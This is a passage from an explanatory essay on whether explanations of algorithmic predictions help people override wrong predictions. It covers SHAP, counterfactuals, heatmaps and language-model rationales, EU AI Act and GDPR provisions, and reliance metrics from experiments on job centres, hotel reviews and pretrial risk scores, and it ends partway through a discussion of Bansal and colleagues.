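# Whether explanations of algorithmic predictions help people disagree with them well

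## What an explanation of a prediction is, and what it is expected to do

People now make many decisions with the help of algorithmic predictions. A bank officer sees a credit score, a doctor sees a suggested treatment, and either may accept the prediction or override it by deciding differently. Designers often add an explanation, meaning anything shown with the prediction and presented as the reasons for it. They hope this will lead people to override the wrong predictions and accept the right ones.

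A public employment service in one European Union country is a typical case. People who lose their jobs there must register to receive financial support, and a counsellor must assess each person's risk of long-term unemployment, which means being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) describe the tool they built for these counsellors. It shows the counsellor an assessment of low, medium or high and a probability score, and she can keep the assessment or replace it with her own. Some counsellors also saw the six features, meaning facts about the candidate such as age or education, that had affected the score most. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports that the model used ninety-five features, so the list left out eighty-nine. When the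 assessment was "high", all six listed features had raised the risk, and any that had lowered it were left out.

Suppose the screen shows "high" for a woman who will in fact find work within three months. The six features are there in the hope that they will help the counsellor recognise the mistake.

### Kinds of explanation

The counsellor's list is a feature attribution, an explanation that lists which inputs raised or lowered a prediction and, in its full form, by how much. The two dominant methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP, which the counsellors saw, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the prediction among the inputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

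A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, give the example of a refused loan: if Tom's salary had been at least £30,000, the system would have offered him the loan. Counterfactuals appeal to designers partly because they seem to show the person affected what they could do about the result.

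A heatmap, or saliency map, explains a prediction about an image by colouring the regions the prediction most depends on. A radiologist, for example, might see a red patch over one part of a lung. A list of features is of little use for images, because the features are pixels.

Some models, such as a six-question scoring sheet or a short decision tree, need no separate explanation because a person can read the whole model. The reader can follow the path from inputs to prediction and redo the calculation by hand. Wan and colleagues describe attributions for larger models as compressed representations, and compression always loses some information.

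The newest kind is the written rationale, a prose justification that a language model generates. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave medical students rationales from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One concerned a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and abnormal blood fats. GPT-4o assigned 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. The rationale compared his laboratory values with their targets. It described atorvastatin as a first-line drug for such patients and fenofibrate as particularly effective against severely raised triglycerides, which he had.

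### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Many of the experiments use SHAP, and its numbers are easy to misread. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference between this candidate's prediction and the average prediction as the payoff.

Write N for the set of all n features and S for any group of them. Let v(S) be the average prediction for people who share the candidate's values on the features in S, with nothing else about them known. The Shapley value of feature i is then

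$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what feature i adds to the prediction once the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when feature i is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

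Suppose a model predicts a candidate's risk of long-term unemployment from two features, whether she has a college degree and whether she is over 56. The average prediction is 0.40. It rises to 0.50 given only that she has a degree, to 0.55 given only that she is over 56, and to 0.70 given both.

| Order of revealing | College adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| College first | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
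| Age first | 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.175 |

The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between 0.70 and 0.40. The features' separate effects add up to only 0.25. The extra 0.05 appears only when both features are present, and the formula splits it evenly between them.

These numbers account only for the difference between 0.70 and 0.40, which is an average over the data. Wan and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this average need not correspond to any candidate a counsellor could meet or imagine. The counsellor may well be comparing the woman in front of her with last week's candidate, or with her own idea of a normal case.

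They also warned that Shapley values shift when a model includes overlapping features. If the example had a second column recording the same fact as age, such as a flag for everyone over 56, and every prediction stayed the same, the formula would give college 0.133, age 0.083 and the flag 0.083. College would move from second place to first, and a counsellor who sees only the top of the list would get a different idea of what drove the score.

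### The model, the world and the written reason

In the example, a degree adds 0.125 to the predicted risk. This describes the model and does not imply that a degree keeps anybody out of work. Graduates who register at a job centre may differ from other graduates, or a degree may be a proxy for something that nobody recorded. Tešić and Hahn add that a feature can be a consequence of the outcome, and that techniques for limiting a model's complexity can remove a true cause from it. Yet an attribution such as "high risk because over 56" is worded the way people ordinarily state causes. SHAP explains the algorithm, which Wan and colleagues say is "easily mistaken as some process in the real world".

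Tešić and Hahn tested whether readers make this mistake with counterfactuals. They asked 93 people for advice on behalf of a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group was told nothing about an AI system. A second group was told that a system had predicted a salary below £30,000, and a third also read a counterfactual for each of nine features. Some of the features were deliberately silly ways to seek a raise. For example, the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant or rented a penthouse. People who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom get the things they mentioned, while the prediction alone had no such effect. The counterfactuals changed people's sense of what would work if Tom tried it but, compared with the prediction alone, did not detectably change how well they thought the features predicted salary. In a second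 experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal, weakened the effect.

The result is suggestive, not decisive. The researchers invented the features, every counterfactual pointed upwards, and participants were asked for a recommendation immediately afterwards, so some may have taken the counterfactual as a hint about the answer wanted. No participant saw a feature attribution. But a line such as "over 56: raises risk" invites the same confusion that the study demonstrated.

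Written rationales carry a different risk, which is that they may be medically sound without explaining why the model made its prediction. Most of the sentences in a rationale could stay the same if the two percentages were swapped. Shapley values, whatever their faults, are calculated from the model's own outputs. A language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, word by word, from the case and the words so far, and nothing in that process ensures that the rationale describes the computation behind the 70% for atorvastatin. A developer can even use one system to make the prediction and another to write the rationale.

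### Disagreeing with a prediction

A counsellor can disagree with a prediction in two ways that are easily confused. Initial disagreement means that her own judgement, before or apart from the advice, differs from the prediction, while an override means that her final decision differs from it. If she privately thinks "low", sees "high" and leaves it at "high", she initially disagrees but does not override. If she also expected "high", but notices in the explanation that the system has the candidate's age wrong and changes the assessment, she overrides the prediction without initially disagreeing. Designers have this sort of override in mind when they add explanations.

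Studies differ in which of the two they can observe. Khanna and colleagues had each student spread 100 points over five drugs before seeing any advice and again afterwards, so they could observe both. The employment service's data contain the counsellors' final assessments but not their beliefs, so Wan and colleagues had to infer those from the pattern of changes the counsellors made.

In the literature on explanation methods, the "disagreement problem" is the finding that two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. It is separate from the question of when people override predictions. The job-centre example with the duplicated age column shows the problem. SHAP gives age 0.083. A cruder method, which deletes one feature at a time and records how far the prediction falls, gives college 0.15 and age zero, because the flag still carries the age information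 after the age column is deleted. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things.

### The expectation, stated as premises

The hope that explanations lead people to override the right predictions to override, and leave the others alone, rests on four premises:

1. People read the explanation.
2. The explanation differs between right and wrong predictions.
3. People can tell the difference.
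4. They act on it, overriding wrong predictions and keeping right ones.

If any one of these steps fails, the explanation cannot improve overrides by this route. A counsellor with a full waiting room may read only the word "high". A person can also see that a prediction is wrong and still not know what to put in its place. A student who correctly rejects one of five drugs still has to choose among the other four.

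The second premise is the least obvious and perhaps the most demanding. Shapley's formula has no term for what happens to the candidate, so the 0.125 and the 0.175 add up to 0.30 whether she finds work next month or is still looking in two years. An attribution can expose an error only if something in it conflicts with information the reader has and the model lacks, such as that an entry is mistaken or that a circumstance makes a feature irrelevant for this person.

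Khanna and colleagues argue that the premise fails for written rationales. A language model writes from what it observes about the case, without access to the true answer, so in their formal model the average quality of the rationale is the same for right and wrong recommendations. But lack of access to the answer doesn't guarantee equal quality. Hard cases produce more errors and might also produce more hesitant prose, in which case the text would carry some signal of error. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

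Explanations can also raise accuracy when the second and third premises are false. The students in that study averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test, while GPT-4o's recommendations were 73.4% accurate. Anything that made the students follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, would tend to raise their scores. Higher average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped anyone disagree well.

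### What European law expects

According to Khanna and colleagues, the transparency rules of the European Union, the United States and China all rest on the premise that people make better decisions when they understand why an algorithm recommends something. The European texts come close to stating this premise, but they require less explanation than Khanna and colleagues' summary suggests.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. *Article 13* (European Commission, consolidated text) requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but the article does not require an explanation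 with every prediction. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it. Legislators presumably expected that being able to interpret an output would help people override it.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. Public authorities that use older high-risk systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

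*Article 86*, again in the European Commission's text, entitles anyone significantly affected by a decision that rests on the output of an Annex III system to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus did not postpone this article. The amended clause on dates, which the compliance firm Holistic AI reproduces as *Article 113*, leaves 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so on its face the right already exists. But it may currently apply in very few cases, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed sections, and the Omnibus exempts the operators of high-risk systems already in use before those sections apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, that exemption covers nearly every system now running.

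The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form that would let her contest the result. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every step would not be enough. The Court accepted that a kind of counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, might be sufficient.

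The person affected holds this right, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court reads that phrase broadly. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. It would be hard to argue that a rationale a language model wrote without regard to the scoring describes what was "actually applied". In the Austrian case, according to the court in Vienna, the information the scoring company gave the woman suggested that she was creditworthy, while the score that lost her the contract rated her a bad risk.

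## How to tell good disagreement from bad

The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, but an override helps only if the prediction was wrong and the person replaces it with something better. To judge overrides, a researcher needs to know whether each prediction was right and whether the person followed it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
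|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| Prediction wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision, if the person picks the right answer (productive override) |

Researchers usually define "appropriate reliance" as following the right predictions and overriding the wrong ones, although *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the term as poorly defined in the literature.

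### The accuracy formula

Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, g the agreement rate (the share of correct predictions that the person follows) and r the recovery rate (the share of wrong predictions that the person replaces with the right answer). Then

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,g+(1-a)\,r$$

The first term covers the correct predictions that the person kept, and the second covers the wrong ones she corrected. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum and calls its two parts correct adherence and correct overriding.

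Suppose an algorithm is right in a share a of cases, and people decide correctly in a share g of the cases it gets right and a share r of the cases it gets wrong. An explanation that changes g by Δg and r by Δr changes people's overall accuracy by a·Δg + (1−a)·Δr. Changes in g therefore matter more when the algorithm is more accurate. If it is accurate enough, an explanation can raise overall accuracy while making people worse at catching mistakes, because they follow more of the correct predictions.

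In an invented example, counsellors who see no explanation follow 80% of right predictions and correct 40% of wrong ones. With an explanation, they follow 88% of the right predictions and correct 25% of the wrong ones.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Without explanation | With explanation | Always following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 72.0% | 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 75.4% | 80% |
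| 60% | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 64.0% | 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 62.8% | 60% |

The counsellors behave identically in both rows. The explanation has the same effect on them each time, yet a researcher who tested it with the first algorithm would report a success and one who tested it with the second would report a failure. The break-even point is an algorithm accuracy of 0.15 ÷ 0.23, or about 65%. (Real people may also adjust to the algorithm. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that they tend to rely too much on good systems and too little on poor ones.)

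If there are only two possible answers, anyone who doesn't correct a wrong prediction has followed it. The counsellors follow 60% of wrong predictions without the explanation and 75% with it. The gap between how often they follow right and wrong predictions shrinks from 20 percentage points to 13, so they are worse at telling the two apart with the explanation, whether or not their accuracy improves.

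Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a milder version of the pattern in the first row. They had 240 people assess used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate by leading people to follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The last column of the table shows the benchmark of always following the algorithm. A person beats it only if her productive overrides outnumber her harmful ones, which are overrides of correct predictions. In 1,000 cases with the 80% algorithm, the counsellors make 80 productive overrides and 160 harmful ones without the explanation, and 50 and 96 with it. The explanation helps, but they would do even better by following every prediction. With the 60% algorithm, the explanation makes the counsellors less accurate, but they are more accurate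 than the algorithm with or without it.

People who see an algorithm's prediction often do worse than the algorithm alone. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their release before trial. One group made their own estimates and then always saw the algorithm's. This group scored 0.770 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the algorithm alone scored 0.802.

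Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. Suppose that following a wrong prediction is c times as bad as rejecting a right one. The explanation then helps overall only if a·Δg + c·(1−a)·Δr is positive. With the 80% algorithm, the gain on correct predictions is 0.064 and the loss on wrong ones is 0.030, so the explanation does more harm than good if c is above about 2.1.

In most jobs, the harm from a wrong decision depends on what was decided, not on whether the person was following advice. A counsellor who wrongly settles on "low" may leave someone without help, while a wrong "high" may waste a place on a course. Noti and Chen also tested a system that gave advice only when it predicted that the advice would improve on the person's own estimate. People using it scored 0.781, slightly better than those who always saw the advice. They wrongly flagged fewer of the defendants who kept to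 their terms (23% against 38%) but missed more of those who did not (51% against 42%). A court that cared mainly about missed violations might well prefer the system that always gave advice, despite its lower score.

### What an override rate leaves out

Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of why counting overrides is not enough. An algorithm makes ten yes-or-no predictions, of which seven are right, and a person overrides three. If she overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. Each time she overrides a correct prediction instead of a wrong one, two more decisions are wrong, because she has changed a right answer and left a wrong one in place. An override rate of 30% can therefore result in an accuracy of 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%. Someone who picked the three at random would average 58%.

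The override rate does set some limits on how well a person can do. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time in a yes-or-no task, a person who overrides more than 20% of its predictions will do worse than the algorithm, because fewer than half of those overrides can be productive. Below that limit, the person's judgement could be anything from very good to very bad. Luck also matters in small samples. In the example with ten predictions, a person who overrides three at random beats the algorithm 18% of the time.

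Override rates also depend heavily on the set-up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people became more likely to override advice, and more accurate, when money depended on their answers. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people accepted the same algorithm's advice 30.5% of the time when it came with every case, but 68.3% when it came with a random selection of cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that design choices like these affect people's decisions from one case to the next, so researchers cannot treat each case as a separate test.

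When there are more than two options, as with the medical students' five drugs, a person can correctly reject a prediction and still choose a wrong answer. The recovery rate doesn't count this as a success, but some measures do. On a multiple-choice question, a person's first answer and the advice can be different and both wrong. If she then keeps her own answer, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts this as appropriate self-reliance. That is a fair judgment of how she handled the advice, but a study using this measure could report good self-reliance among people who rarely reach the right answer.

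### Trust and reliance

Many experiments ask people how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do, and one can exist without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best option available. In the paper's experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, explanations made people more willing to switch to correct advice, but average trust hardly changed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

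*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire answers about relying on a system and how often they followed its recommendations, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Opinions and behaviour also differed in a study cited by *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as AI, but relied on it just as much.

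Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how much people rely on a system would not show whether their reliance was appropriate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of measurement in this field, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

### When to ask for the person's own judgement

In the simplest experiment, people see the case and the prediction together and make one decision. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this design because many real decisions are made this way, with no record of what the person thought beforehand. Researchers can use it to measure the agreement rate and the recovery rate, but not initial disagreement. When a person follows a correct prediction, they cannot tell whether it changed her mind or matched what she already thought.

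Having people judge both before and after the advice solves that problem and lets researchers measure how far numerical estimates move. The "weight of advice" is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice, so 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) applies this measure to pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. The average weight was 0.51, meaning the experts moved about halfway to the AI's figure. They moved towards it both when doing so would improve their estimates and when it would make them worse.

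The drawback of asking people for a first answer is that it may change their final one. They may cling to what they have already said, or think harder than they otherwise would; *Thinking Twice* (2026) treats a first unaided attempt as a way to encourage reflection. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on classifying everyday images, in which people who judged first followed the AI less often. They followed it closer to the ideal amount, but their decisions were less accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest and found a similar pattern. Judging first brought people's overall reliance on the algorithm closer to the ideal amount, but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. An effect of explanations in a before-and-after study may therefore not carry over to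 a counsellor who sees the score as soon as she opens the file.

A third design reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages. The person judges the case alone, answers again after seeing the prediction, and answers a third time after seeing the explanation. The difference between the last two answers isolates what the explanation added for that person and that case, which neither of the simpler designs can do. But by the third question people may have settled on an answer, or may take being asked again as a hint to change it. Researchers can also remove the prediction. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) includes a group that sees an explanation without a recommendation, which helps show whether the explanation is useful on its own, though this group has no recommendation to override.

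### Measures that start from disagreement

Schemmer and colleagues' two widely used measures of appropriate reliance are based on the before-and-after design. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when they started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they started out right and the advice was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the algorithm agreed from the start, because following advice one already agrees with is little evidence of reliance.

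They tried the measures on 200 people, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Half saw only the algorithm's answer. The other half also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
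| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

With two possible answers, people who resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time followed it 28.1% of the time, which is almost exactly how often they switched to right advice. Anyone who kept their first answer about seven times in ten, without looking at the advice, would produce the same numbers. The figures therefore don't support Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

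The case for explanations is a little better. With explanations, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice about 30.6% of the time, a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 1.5 points without explanations. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were not simply relying on the AI more, since self-reliance did not fall significantly. But each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, and the change in the gap depends on four percentages, so a change of about 7 points could easily be due to chance.

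These measures also miss the kind of override that designers have in mind when they add explanations. The counsellor, for example, expected "high" too until she noticed that the age was wrong. Because she and the algorithm agreed at first, neither measure counts her override. Schemmer and colleagues regard such cases as collaboration, not reliance, and set them aside. The recovery rate includes them because it covers every wrong prediction, whatever the person first thought.

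### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Adding up the labels in the table of four outcomes can mislead researchers. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 cases. A person wrongly overrides 5 of the correct predictions, follows 9 of the wrong ones and corrects 1. She makes 14 mistakes, 9 of which look like overreliance. But she gets 86 cases right, and would have gotten 90 right by never overriding the algorithm. On average she relies on it too little, even though most of her mistakes come from following it. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance causes this contradiction because it confuses how often to follow the algorithm with which cases to follow it in.

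They separate the two by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the prediction, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. This requires four scores:

- R₀, the score from always backing whichever of the person and the algorithm is better on average
- R, the score of the ideal decision-maker
- Rₘ, the best score possible for someone who follows the algorithm as often as the real person does
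- B, the real person's score

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

If the four scores are 70, 80, 78 and 73, the reliance loss is 2/10 and the discrimination loss is 5/10. This person follows the algorithm about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases, so a warning to trust it less would not help her much.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school test questions. People followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the algorithm was much better than the participants. Because even the ideal decision-maker could barely improve on always following it, the experiment could not have shown much benefit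 from combining human and algorithmic judgment.

An explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker because, as Guo and colleagues note, it is derived from the case and the prediction, which she already has and understands perfectly. If explanations improve real people's decisions, they must do so by helping people notice or interpret information already in the case or the prediction.

The method assumes that the person ends up with either her own first answer or the algorithm's, so it cannot account for a third answer that the explanation prompts. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text, because nobody can observe how often the algorithm is right on identical cases. The main estimates treat each outcome as knowable in advance, which overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they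 grouped similar cases instead.

Many experiments do not define a best achievable decision. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know how the evidence relates to the outcome and how their answers will be scored. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the algorithm was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its answers would be wrong, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was. A participant who sensibly assumed that the algorithm was usually right would have looked overreliant.

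Hullman and colleagues also want researchers to judge decisions by the information available at the time rather than by the outcome. If seven in ten candidates with the same record and the same prediction stay out of work for a year, "high" may be the best assessment for all ten, including the three who find jobs. A researcher who counts those three as overreliance is blaming the counsellor for bad luck. Over many cases, luck evens out in a comparison of two groups, but it still limits the recovery rate, because nobody could have known that some of the wrong predictions were wrong. A recovery rate of 25% might therefore be very poor or close to the best anyone could do.

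### What researchers measure now

Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Of these, 16 report accuracy, 10 report relative AI reliance and 9 report relative self-reliance. The before-and-after design has become standard, with 20 papers using it and only 4 using a single decision (some use both). Since the review excluded papers that measured only accuracy or agreement, practice across the field is probably weaker.

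Twenty of the 22 papers relied on novices, mostly members of the public or crowd workers, so there is little evidence on professionals such as counsellors or doctors. Seven of the papers simulated the AI system instead of building one. More papers measure overreliance (13) than underreliance (8). An explanation that merely made people suspicious of every prediction would reduce overreliance, so it would look successful in a study that measured nothing else.

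## Whether explanations beat a bare prediction on average

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the prediction. Many studies instead compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who work alone, which mostly measures the value of the prediction. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments of both kinds. People who saw predictions with explanations outperformed people working alone by about half a standard deviation, but outperformed people who saw only predictions by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

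### Real and random highlights

In an early experiment, explanations appeared to help a lot. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance, while a simple model was right 87% of the time. Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. One group saw only the model's answer. Other groups saw the answer along with either a heatmap shading the ten words with the most weight in the model, a heatmap shading ten random words, two similar reviews from the training data, or a statement that the model was about 87% accurate.

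| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Followed right predictions | Followed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Random shading | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Heatmap | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Statement of accuracy | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

The heatmap raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, but random shading produced about 70% of that gain. Lai and Tan point out that people followed the model significantly more often with the real heatmap than with the random one, and conclude that they got some useful information from the word weights. The last two columns make this doubtful. The heatmap made people follow right predictions 14.3 points more often and wrong ones 14.1 points more often, so they were no better at telling the two apart. (Each figure for wrong predictions rests on only about 200 judgements,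 so small differences in that column mean little.)

A plain statement of the model's accuracy worked better than the heatmap, even when the statement was false. When Lai and Tan told people that the model was about 50% accurate, which would make its answers worthless in this task, people still scored 70.1%. Almost anything added to the prediction seems to have made people follow it more often, which was bound to help because the model was actually 87% accurate and the people were otherwise guessing.

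*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs. People working alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw the model's guess were wrong by 8.4. Adding a heatmap of the facial features the model had used brought the average error to 8.0. The error was 8.5 with a heatmap from a second model, trained to pick up irrelevant cues in the background, and 8.7 with a random heatmap that avoided the face. None of the differences between heatmaps, or between any heatmap and the bare prediction, was statistically significant. Giving the model a name, Pat, and a cartoon face also brought the error to 8.0.

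Some people noticed the bad heatmaps, and one wrote that the highlights were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". But on average people rated even the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the good ones. Bad heatmaps also did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model.

Following the model more closely could have helped people more in the review task than in the age task. In the review task, people with the bare prediction were 25 points less accurate than the model. In the age task, they were already as accurate as the model, which was off by 8.5 years on average, and the researchers had told them how well it performed. The age experiment had about 83 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of one year, but it could easily have missed a real benefit of a few months.

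### Risk scores with reasons attached

Three experiments tested explanations on the kind of record that a court or public agency might use. The largest was in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). In it, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial, and 732 others estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 cases. The explanation listed the features that noticeably raised or lowered the algorithm's score.

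On a scale where 1 is perfect, people judging defendants scored 0.750 on their own and 0.774 when they saw only the algorithm's prediction, while the algorithm scored 0.803. People who also saw an explanation did not score significantly differently from those who saw only the prediction, and the same was true for loans. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction raised the score for defendants to 0.782. Telling them after each case what had happened lowered it to 0.751, apparently because they began answering 0% or 100%.

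Green and Chen also checked whether people relied more on the algorithm when its prediction was better. With explanations, people judging loans did, but people judging defendants relied on it less in those cases. Because the effect reversed between two similar tasks, it is hard to credit the explanation for the benefit in the loan task.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, simplified the task to a choice between two answers. They had 300 people judge either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone had a high income. The explanation was a rule listing a few facts about the person that were enough on their own to determine the model's prediction. For income, seeing the prediction made people more accurate, but adding the rule made no significant difference. For reoffending, neither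 the prediction nor the rule helped. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, 14 were more accurate than the model, 10 who saw no explanation and 4 who did. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

Both experiments used explanations that listed reasons for the prediction. Counterfactual explanations might have done better. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) compared the two types in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, where 559 people each rated 30 defendants' risk of reoffending before trial. Some saw SHAP explanations, which showed either a full list of features or only the strongest one in each direction. Others saw counterfactuals, which were three invented variations of the defendant for whom the model would have predicted the opposite. These could differ from the real defendant either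 in any feature or only in age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

| Shown with the defendant's record | Share of the gap between unaided people and the model that people closed |
|---|---|
| Risk score only | 56% |
| Score and full SHAP list | 54% |
| Score and strongest SHAP features | 47% |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 45% |
| Score and restricted counterfactuals | 38% |

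All four explanation groups did better than people working alone, so without the first row the study would have looked like a success for explanations. None did better than people who saw only the score. One participant complained that the counterfactuals told him "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". (Others disliked how far the invented defendants were from the real ones.)

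The varied counterfactuals were the only explanations that significantly improved people's judgements when the model was wrong. But this was one success in four comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If the improvement is real, it must have been offset by worse judgements when the model was right, because the people who saw these explanations did no better overall than people who saw only the score. They may have become more sceptical of every prediction.

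### When people are as good as the algorithm

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, criticized how earlier researchers had tested explanations. In the published experiments they examined, the algorithm was usually far more accurate than the people. Explanations brought people closer to the algorithm's accuracy, but the algorithm alone would have done better still. Because the people had so little to contribute, these experiments were a poor test of whether explanations help people catch an algorithm's errors.

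They therefore chose cases on which people and the algorithm were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people, some of whom judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, while others answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). The comparison group saw the algorithm's answer and its confidence, which makes for a stricter test of explanations than showing the answer alone. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words or phrases picked out by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer, based on a test-preparation book.

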